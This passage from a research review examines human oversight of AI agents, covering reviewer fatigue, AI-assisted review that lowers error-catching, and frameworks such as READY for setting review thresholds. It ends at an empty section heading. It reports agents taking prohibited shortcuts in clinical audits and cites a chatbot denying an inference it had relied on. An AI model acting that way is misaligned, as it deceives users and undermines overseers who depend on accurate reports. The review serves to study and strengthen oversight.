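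The study's index of verification load combines failures, the time until the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses and switches. AI help lowered workload, saved time and made the code more correct. But stress and fatigue rose over successive tasks, and the index statistically accounted for part of that rise. Checking may not have been what made people tired, because the researchers assigned the type of help and not the amount of checking, and tired people may also pause more and make more mistakes. The tasks had known right answers and nearly all the work was done in one session, so the index might behave differently in a large project.

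This index counts pauses as part of verification load, which designers would presumably want to reduce. But in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who fixed the silent defect spent more of their time not typing. An interface could therefore score better on verification load because its users had stopped thinking about what might be wrong. Designers who use such an index should also measure how many defects people find.

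People may not notice the extra effort of working with an AI assistant. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read short Java programs with and without Google's Gemini. A small motor on the arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and the students pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Slower responses indicate that the main task is taking more attention. Responses were 11.2% slower with Gemini, even after the researchers removed the periods when students were typing. They were still 6.9% slower during a quiz afterwards, when Gemini was no longer available.

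The students did not rate the work with Gemini as significantly more or less demanding, and their quiz scores were almost identical (3.22 and 3.23 out of 4). Many scores were close to the maximum, so the quiz could have missed a benefit on harder programs. Having to attend to a second screen may account for part of the slowdown. Still, the result is a reason not to measure the effort of review by questionnaire alone.

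None of these experiments shows that fatigue makes people miss more defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people did better in the second half of the session, so any tiredness mattered less than practice or feedback. But a working programmer may review an agent's code every day. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

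*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Yu, Liu and colleagues that followed people reviewing code changes submitted by agents. With repeated exposure, reviewers approved more of the changes and wrote fewer comments on individual lines. One of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* said they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because an agent constantly asked for confirmation. Rising approval could be a sensible response if the agents' code was improving or reviewers had learned which changes were safe. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes contained defects.

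## Whether AI assistance helps people correct AI errors

Developers who cannot keep up with an agent's code could ask another AI to help them review it. An assistant can find evidence, suggest alternatives or point to likely faults much faster than a person. But it may make the same mistakes as the system under review, and a reviewer who follows it would then approve errors they would have caught alone. Researchers can detect this only if they report people's accuracy separately for cases where the assistant was wrong.

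*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a large study of whether AI assistance helps people correct AI errors. Complementarity means that people and AI make different mistakes, so combining them could work better than using either alone. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, with three judgments per item in each of three conditions. The items came from eight datasets. For some, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Others tested facts, cultural knowledge and reasoning. Because people cannot correct a model that makes no errors, the researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. The study's error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary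 use.

### Top-N assistance and subtask delegation

One group of participants worked alone. Another had Top-N assistance, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three of its most likely answers, each with a short argument, and the person chose the final answer. The interface shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that people could not just pick the answer it ranked highest.

A further group used iterative subtask delegation with Gemini 3 Flash, which works as follows:

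1. The model states the overall goal and splits the task into subtasks.
2. It answers each subtask several times and treats the share of matching answers as its confidence.
3. The interface fills in the confident answers, which the person can edit, and leaves the others blank for the person to complete.
4. The model either splits the unresolved subtasks further or combines all the answers into a final response for the person to review.

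The person is supposed to contribute where the model is unsure, but on the cultural questions the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. Most people were therefore reviewing the model's answers rather than supplying missing ones.

### Why overall accuracy hardly moved

Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three people as the human answer and compared it with the answer that the model gave on its own. They used four measures:

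- Opportunity (Ω) is the share of all items that people get right and the model gets wrong.
- Risk (R) is the share of all items that people get wrong and the model gets right.
- q₀ is people's accuracy on the items that the model gets wrong.
- q₁ is people's accuracy on the items that the model gets right.

If the model is right on a share *a* of the items, then

people's accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

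Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and people working alone on 62.5%. Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%. With Top-N assistance, q₀ fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while q₁ rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 76.3% to 83.6%. The table converts these rates to counts for 1,000 typical items, rounded to whole items.

| | Model right (653 items) | Model wrong (347 items) | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
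| People right, working alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People right, with Top-N | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but their overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. They lost 56 correct answers where the model was wrong but gained 48 where it was right.

The pattern would be even harder to notice with a better model. The gains and losses cancel out when the model is right on about 69% of items. If the model were right on 95% and q₀ and q₁ stayed the same, Top-N would raise people's accuracy from about 74% to 80%. A company that measured only accuracy would call the assistant a success, even though its reviewers would be correcting 21% of the model's errors, down from 37%.

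Subtask delegation had a similar effect. Compared with Gemini's own answers, q₀ fell from 36.2% to 21.8% and q₁ rose by 11.5 points, which lifted overall accuracy to 64.5%. People working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, compared with 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation, while accuracy on the safe plans rose with assistance.

### How an assistant talks people out of a right answer

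In one deception item, for example, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched the user's demographic group. The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is a man. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information about that. The answer key labels this deceptive because the chatbot denied an inference it had just relied on.

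All three people working alone correctly answered "deceptive". Top-N showed an argument for each possible answer. Its argument for "not deceptive" was that the chatbot had truthfully said it did not know the user's gender, which makes sense to anyone who reads only the last message. Two of the three people who used Top-N chose "not deceptive", although they could also see the argument for the correct answer.

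When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also listed, people who picked a listed answer usually picked the wrong one. They picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on the items about chatbot replies. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Hiding the ranking evidently did not stop people from reaching the model's preferred answer, perhaps because its argument for that answer was more convincing. Some of these items may also mislead people who have no help. The labels for the chatbot replies call for particular caution, because the people who originally chose between the replies had seen earlier parts of the conversation that the participants had not.

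*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study that tested versions of both methods, had a more encouraging result. On items where the model had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Almost all of the reliable gain came where the model's suggestion was right (17.4 points), but people did no worse where it was wrong. The model's arguments for wrong answers may be less persuasive when its confidence is low, in which case assistance would do the most damage when the model is wrong with high confidence.

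### Why q₀ is not a catch rate

The "model wrong" items are those that the model got wrong when it worked alone, and the advice people saw on them could have differed, so the fall in q₀ does not prove that people stopped catching errors in the assistant's advice. On two datasets, which together hold 1,527 of the 3,957 items, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it assisted people. Some people may therefore have received bad advice on questions that the model got right alone.

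This matters most for a set of 300 factual questions on which Top-N lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. We calculate that without that set, Top-N would have raised overall accuracy by a little over one point instead of lowering it.

Subtask delegation could also mislead people when the model's own answer was correct. For one question, people had to name a Danish film director born 24 years after a singer and 60 years after a producer. Gemini's own final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the interface never displayed it. Three people each saw a different fact about an older Danish figure, reasoned from it and arrived at a different wrong director. In the study's results, this counts as people getting an item wrong that the model got right, although nobody had rejected the model's answer.

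A model can also do better in conversation than when asked directly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so those people did not need to catch an error.

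q₀ differs from a catch rate in other ways. People who worked alone had no AI answer to reject, so their q₀ measures how well they did the task. Someone who rejects the model's wrong answer but replaces it with another wrong one catches the error without raising q₀.

The comparison between groups is also observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. Some groups were very small. Only 11 people made all of the at least 1,920 unassisted judgments about the household robot, while 43 people used subtask delegation. A few unusually careful people could have made the unassisted results look better.

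The researchers also describe two mistakes in their own data. Old ratings had given the unassisted group about seven votes per factual question, while the assisted groups had about three, and larger committees tend to be more accurate. On the cultural questions, a program that read the answers had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the ratings from subtask delegation. Correcting this second mistake removed most of the apparent benefit of subtask delegation on those questions.

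The fall in q₀ is still meaningful. It appeared with both methods, and accuracy on unsafe robot plans fell without any difference in web search to explain it. Assisted people's errors overlapped more with the model's errors, but the data do not show how much of this change came from people accepting bad advice.

### The ideal selector and the rules that fell short of it

If people and the model make different mistakes, a system could collect both answers and choose between them. An ideal selector would pick the right answer whenever either side had it. It would get everything that the model gets right, plus the opportunity:

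65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

A second model would not easily replace the human contribution here. On the held-out items, an ideal selector reached 78.1% accuracy when it paired people with Gemini and 79.1% when it paired them with Sonnet, but only 74.9% when it paired the two models. People were less accurate overall than either model, but their mistakes were more distinctive. For example, they refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that people accepted. Assistance reduces this potential benefit. With Top-N, Ω falls to about 7%, so the same ideal selector could reach only about 72%.

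In practice, a selector has to choose between a person's answer and a model's without access to the correct one. Shi and colleagues tried rules that chose the more confident side, used people's answers whenever the model's confidence was low, or used both confidence scores to predict which side was correct. They tested the rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they reported the rule that did best on the test items, which favours the rules. Even so, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of people or the model alone, whichever was better.

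Confidence was a weak guide to who was right. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the three people, where 50% would be chance. Sonnet was often consistently wrong about unsafe household tasks. In 39 cases where people were right, it gave the same wrong answer every time, so its confidence tied with theirs and the rule kept Sonnet's answer. One rule for Gemini never chose the human answer, so it missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected.

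Some rules helped a little. When Sonnet was paired with unassisted people, choosing the more confident side's answer raised accuracy over all the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%, far below the ideal selector's 79.1%.

The fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* had more success with a similar rule. Its AI rater judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. When people took over the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, because people judged 71.3% of those sentences correctly and the AI only 60.5%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

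Giving people evidence without a verdict raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, but some of them had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, practised people without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Assistance that suits beginners may therefore need to change or be removed as they improve.

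### Checking extracted data with an article, passages or an explanation

An experiment with seeded errors avoids the main difficulty with q₀, because the researchers know which wrong answer each person saw. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), from Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about conservation. Each article had five facts, such as the study's location and main finding, and about 30% of the facts were wrong.

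The researchers used an open model, GPT-OSS 20B, to write the right answers and then plausible wrong ones. One article described feeding predators so that they would leave a rare bird's nests alone. The right answer for its main finding was that the share of nests lost to predators fell from 53% to 22%, and the equally plausible wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35%.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of help:

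- the full article as a PDF
- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, according to a standard search formula
- an explanation of the answer by GPT-OSS 20B, without the article

The paper reports accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, we can calculate the catch rate (H) from the difference between the two:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2H − 1)

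For the explanation group, 80.8% minus 86.5% is −5.7 points, which gives a catch rate of about 41%. The false alarm rate then follows from the accuracy.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
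| False alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either other group. They made up for most of those misses by accepting nearly every right answer. All three groups were similarly able to tell right answers from wrong ones (signal-detection sensitivity, d′, was roughly 1.8 to 2.0), but the explanations made people much more willing to accept an answer. People with explanations also trusted the extracted answers more, although they rated their trust in the explanations no higher than the other groups rated their trust in the article or the passages.

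This was a harsh test of explanations. The prompt told the model to justify the answer, right or wrong, though the model sometimes objected. Participants were told that "a different AI" would check the answer. Those who believed an independent checker had approved it had good reason to accept it, and they had no article to check it against. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a one-sided explanation that looks like a check. An explanation with links to the source, or one from a model told to look for problems, might have done better.

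Passages cut checking time by more than a quarter without a clear loss of accuracy, but they also led people to reject more correct answers. When answers were lists or summaries, people were most accurate with the full article, probably because three paragraphs could leave out something important. The participants were members of the public checking popular articles, so professional data curators might use any of the three options differently.

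### Assistance that argues against the answer

Including the case for the other answer can make an explanation less one-sided. Recchia and colleagues tried this with 192 people who answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question GPT-3.5 and knew it was right most of the time. Half first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both possible answers.

People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong. But their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, with a Brier score (an average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.376 compared with 0.329.

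This does not necessarily conflict with the poor results for Top-N, which also showed arguments for several answers. Shi and colleagues compared their participants with people who had no AI, whereas everyone in this experiment talked to an AI. Seeing both sides may weaken the influence of an AI's preferred answer but still leave people less independent than they would be without AI.

AI critique looks only for faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known success, CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then ranked critiques of that code. The rankings taught CriticGPT to find real problems.

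The researchers tested CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some wrote their reviews alone. Others started from CriticGPT's comments, which were attached to the relevant lines, and could delete, edit or add to them. Other contractors then judged the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

Reviewers who used CriticGPT covered the serious problems substantially more often than reviewers working alone. They also included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did by itself, because they often deleted its comments.

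The format may have helped because a complaint about a particular line gives the reviewer something to test. Reviewers who had the whole program and could run it were able to dismiss false complaints. The people who read explanations of extracted data had neither advantage.

But the human reviewers did not make CriticGPT's reviews more comprehensive. They deleted comments more often than they added them, which suggests that they seldom found serious bugs the critic had missed. An error that both models overlook could still get through, and reviewers might look less carefully when the critic reports no problems, though the experiment did not test this directly. It also used short pieces of code, while a coding agent would normally change multiple files.

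The researchers also tested the critic on answers that human raters had already called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably found mistakes that people had missed, but the two percentages can't be compared fairly. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and those raters could see its critique.

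### When people and AI have done better together

Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT did better than people alone but didn't find more errors than the AI alone. This was already the usual result before generative AI was common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

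The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

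The AI's accuracy was the same in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know the subject can also tell when to trust the AI, whereas people whose judgments of hotel reviews are little better than guesses cannot. If this is right, a reviewer's own skill at the task matters more as models improve, because the remaining errors are harder to recognise.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and did better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although that gain was not statistically significant. Approving or rejecting an agent's work is a choice among fixed options, while rewriting a faulty report is closer to creation. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the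 job in advance, too few to tell whether that helps.

In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both comparisons, but they may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only small samples of what the agents had extracted.

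In this analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. That is compatible with the data-extraction study, where explanations led people to accept nearly every right answer and miss most of the wrong ones. When an AI is usually right, people can improve their results just by agreeing with it more often. Neither analysis separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so neither shows whether assistance made people better at correcting the AI's errors.

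## Measuring how much human review an agent needs

Checking everything an agent does would use up much of the time it saves, so companies usually want people to review only part of its work. An oversight policy is a rule that determines which cases or actions go to a person, and its oversight burden is the amount of review it requires. The policy determines whether to ask for human work at all, whereas the selection rules in the previous section chose between existing human and model answers.

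*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), for measuring how much review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and would benefit if companies wanted such a test before using an agent.

### How READY chooses and tests a policy

1. **Define success.** The company describes the job, collects representative cases with known answers and decides what counts as success. This can include how the agent did the work as well as its final answer. The company also sets a reliability target and states how well it expects reviewers to perform and what they cost.
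2. **Run the agent.** The agent does every case alone. READY records the trace, whether the agent succeeded, and a signal that would be available in real use, such as the agent's stated confidence.
3. **Choose a policy.** Using only some of the cases, READY compares the candidate policies and picks the cheapest one that meets the target.
4. **Freeze the policy and test it.** READY applies the policy, unchanged, to the remaining cases. If the policy fails, the company can't adjust it and test it again on the same cases.

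The simplest kind of policy has a single confidence threshold, τ. The company accepts an answer if the agent's confidence is at least τ and sends it to a person otherwise. The reliability of the agent and reviewers together is

R(τ) = c(τ) × a(τ) + [1 − c(τ)] × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that are right after the review. The average cost per case is

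C(τ) = cost of running the agent + cost of one review × [1 − c(τ)]

READY looks for the threshold that

minimises C(τ) subject to R(τ) ≥ Y

where Y is the reliability target. The agent runs on every case anyway, so if every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one that sends the fewest cases to people.

In the READY study, review starts after the agent finishes, so researchers can try many thresholds on the same saved runs. If a person can step in partway through, their intervention changes the rest of the run, so each policy needs new runs. READY's mathematics covers policies that allow this, but the study did not test any.

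A threshold that barely meets the target on the cases used to choose it often misses it on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore choose a policy that exceeds the target by five percentage points. In the final test, they require the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to reach the target. They tried 31 targets on each of 16 agent systems, and 95% of the policies qualified. Without the margin, only 46% did.

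The result is a deployment profile, which lists the policy, whether it qualified, the reliability achieved and the uncertainty in that figure, the share of cases people must review, the operating cost, any risk of especially serious failures, and the assumptions behind these results. A profile applies only to one version of the agent doing one kind of work. If the company changes the model or its tools, it has to run the cases again. If it only revises its estimate of the reviewers, it can recalculate the profile from the saved runs.

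### The clinical-audit study

The study used hospital cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test Scale AI had published a month earlier. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the time of the scan and the patient's blood results before and after it, check for existing kidney failure, and apply the clinical definition. It answers "yes", "no" or one of two types of "indeterminate", either for lack of data or for medical ambiguity, and gives its confidence as a percentage.

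Clinicians developed 25 such audits, which the team applied to real, anonymised patient records to make 750 cases. Several AI models then produced the reference answers from the clinicians' specifications, and clinicians reviewed a sample of the cases. An answer therefore counts as right in the study if it matches this largely AI-made key.

The researchers used 375 cases to choose policies and another 375 to test them. In the first set, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But for the models to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

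Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where chance would give 50%. Both signals are weak, but Sonnet 5's is more useful for deciding which answers to check.

It may look as if all this review raises reliability by only about three points, from 73% to 76%. However, 76% is the minimum that the policy has to guarantee, and its expected reliability is much higher. The paper's figures imply the following counts for the 375 test cases:

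| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 260 (69.3%) | 282 (75.2%) |
| Accepted without review | 228, of which 50 wrong | 264, of which 43 wrong |
| Sent to review | 147, of which 65 wrong | 111, of which 50 wrong |
| Assumed right after review | about 132 of 147 | about 100 of 111 |
| Expected reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Review therefore adds about 13 points for GPT-5.4 and 10 for Sonnet 5. It still takes a lot of human work, partly because more than half of the cases sent to people were already right. The safety margin also increases the amount of review. A Sonnet 5 policy chosen for a 71% target reviewed only 12% of cases, and the lower end of its interval was 78.3%, high enough to meet the 76% target too. But nobody could have known this before the test, and choosing that policy afterwards would have defeated the purpose of testing on separate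 cases.

The counts also weaken the comparison between the two agents. The agents were almost equally accurate on the first half of the cases, but Sonnet 5 was six points more accurate on the second half. With samples this small, the near tie is weak evidence that the agents are equally accurate, and a different split of the cases might also change the difference in how much human review they appear to need.

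Some of the other results depend on how finely an agent reports its confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both right on 66.4% of the first half, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, but Qwen needed human review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%. No threshold brought Qwen close to the target reliability, so its policy overshot to 87.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and met the target only by sending every case to a person. The paper rightly recommends comparing agents over a range of targets instead of just one.

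READY considers only a set of candidate policies and finds the one that requires the least review. The researchers also tried sending every "indeterminate" answer to review, along with any other answer below a confidence threshold. On average across all the targets, this required slightly less review than the threshold alone (48.9% against 53.0%), because "indeterminate" answers were wrong much more often. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time.

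The amount of review needed also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent broke a rule about how to investigate, such as by taking a prohibited shortcut, though its answer may still have been right. Counting those runs as failures raised the review needed at the 76% target to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5.

### The reviewer that READY assumes

No clinician reviewed the agents' answers in this study. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would be correct after review, regardless of which agent handled the case or how hard it was. They state this assumption openly and make every result conditional on it, but they don't show that real reviewers could reach 90%.

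The assumption is demanding. A reviewer who approved all 147 of the GPT-5.4 cases without reading them would get 82 right, or 56%. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct about 77% of GPT-5.4's errors, or about 78% of Sonnet 5's, without spoiling any good answers. By comparison, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects.

Reviewers are also unlikely to succeed at the same rate on every case. Cases that an agent is unsure about may be hard for people too, and a reviewer who reads the agent's report may accept its mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success may depend on which cases a policy selects, but they keep the rate constant in their calculations.

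Changing the assumption changes the comparison between agents:

| Reviewed cases assumed right | Review needed for GPT-5.4 | Review needed for Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two agents need almost the same amount of review. At 80%, nine of the 16 systems qualify only if they send every case to a person.

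READY also calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which a policy would still qualify. This is more useful than the headline result because a company can compare it with its own reviewers' success rate. The minimum is 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. To reach these rates, reviewers would have to correct about 56% of the mistakes they receive from GPT-5.4 and about 28% of those from Sonnet 5, assuming they introduce no new ones. If reviewers corrected 39%, Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify but GPT-5.4's would not.

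### A worked example with imperfect reviewers

Suppose an agent is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and its policy sends 300 cases to people for review. Those 300 contain 120 of the 200 errors. This is a fairly good policy, since 300 cases chosen at random would contain about 60. But nobody reviews the other 80 errors, so even perfect reviewers can't raise reliability above 92%.

| What reviewers do | Reviewed cases right afterwards | All cases right |
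|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 60% | 80.0% |
| Correct 39% of the errors and spoil 5% of the good work | 73% | 83.8% |
| Correct 39% of the errors and spoil nothing | 76% | 84.7% |
| Perform as READY assumes | 90% | 89.0% |
| Correct every error and spoil nothing | 100% | 92.0% |

Reviewers who correct 39% of 120 errors add about 47 right answers, compared with 120 if they corrected every error. If they also made 26% of the 180 right answers wrong, they would undo the whole gain.

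Even if the reviewers checked all 1,000 cases and never made a correct answer wrong, they would correct only 78 of the 200 errors, bringing accuracy to 87.8%. No oversight policy could reach a 90% target, so a company with that target would need better reviewers or a better agent.

The 39% figure comes from programming tasks, so clinicians auditing records could do much better or worse. A company could instead measure its own reviewers' rate on a sample of the cases its policy selects. READY accepts a measured rate in place of an assumed one, and the paper recommends using the lower end of the measured rate's confidence interval.

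### Three other measures of when people should step in

Three other proposals address parts of the problem that READY's clinical study leaves out. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether stepping in would improve the outcome. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents ReInBench, a collection of agent errors that shows how often agents recover without help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) proposes the Intervention Reduction Rate, which measures how much less oversight an agent needs after a change.

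None of these studies, including READY's, measured a person overseeing an agent at work. People only helped to prepare or check the data.

| Measure | Who or what reviewed or stepped in | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| READY | Nobody, because a formula assumed the result | Clinicians developed the audits and checked a sample of cases |
| Intervention value | An expert program or GPT-5.4 | Nothing during the runs |
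| ReInBench | Nobody | Three researchers checked the error labels |
| Intervention Reduction Rate | A rule-based program | Two annotators checked a sample of its verdicts |

### Failure risk and the value of intervening

READY's threshold sends people the cases where the agent is least confident, but people can't always rescue a task that is likely to fail. Suppose two runs each have an 82% chance of failing if the agent continues, and a person who took over could complete the task only in the first. It makes sense to intervene in the first run and stop the second, but both would get the same failure score.

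*Calibration Is Not Control* therefore compares the expected result of each action from the same point in a run:

advantage of intervening = Q(intervene) − Q(continue)

Q is the expected value of the outcome minus costs, and the paper calls Q(intervene) the intervention value. If quitting is also possible, the best action is the one with the highest Q.

In READY's formula, the expected gain in reliability from reviewing a case is h minus the chance that the agent is already right. Because h is the same for every case, review helps most where the agent is most likely to be wrong. This stops being true if reviewers are much better at correcting some errors than others, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were.

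To measure the advantage, the researchers used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with agents built on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replayed each run to a chosen point and then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. They used the results to train predictors that differed only in what they predicted. One predicted whether the agent would fail if it continued, and another predicted the value of a handover.

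The measure of success was regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best action. Regret fell from 0.51 with the failure predictor to 0.09 with the handover predictor. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, so a high predicted risk was little help in choosing between them.

Recalibrating a risk score doesn't fix this. It adjusts the scores so that, for example, runs with a score of 80% fail 80% of the time, but it usually leaves the runs in the same order. In one test, recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

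The researchers then tried their approach on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called:

| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Expected results of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The better rule produced more successes with less help. However, both learned rules could also quit, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from better handovers and how much from better decisions about quitting. The gains were much smaller on maths and general-knowledge questions, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer.

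This would be harder to do with human reviewers. Researchers can replay a simulation and call a program from hundreds of points, but people would have to attempt real corrections and would remember cases they had already seen. Fewer trials might be enough, though. In another of the paper's experiments, a quarter of the additional trial interventions, chosen where the predictor was most uncertain, gave 92% of the benefit.

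### Errors that agents fix themselves

Intervening can also be unnecessary when the agent is about to correct its own mistake. ReInBench contains 1,259 traces from both successful and failed runs. The agents made 1,403 errors in these traces and recovered from 725 of those errors (52%) without help.

In one trace, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and later reopened the airline's website to continue. A person who intervened immediately would have solved a problem the agent could handle on its own.

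| Tasks | Model | Errors that the agent recovered from |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop and browser tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 60.9% |
| Web tasks | GPT-5 | 32.8% |

The web tasks used a different agent program and less detailed records, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at recovering. When agents recovered, they typically needed two steps on the desktop and browser tasks and three on the web tasks, but the slowest recovery took 78 steps. A policy could therefore wait a few steps before calling a person, as long as the agent's next actions are easy to undo. Waiting would be a poor choice just before the agent makes a payment or sends an email.

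Agents can recover from every error and still fail the task. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably have both more recoveries and more successes, so these figures don't show how much recovery contributed.

Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers then checked every label. The researchers could see the models' labels and explanations, which may have influenced them. When the models disagreed, the researchers went back to the full trace and agreed on new labels.

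Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. On the desktop and browser tasks, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors the agent did not recover from, depending on the agent's model. A policy based on it would therefore leave at least a quarter of those errors without help. The team did not intervene in any of the tasks, so the study can't show whether helping with the predicted errors would have let the agent complete more of them.

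### Counting the work of watching and intervening

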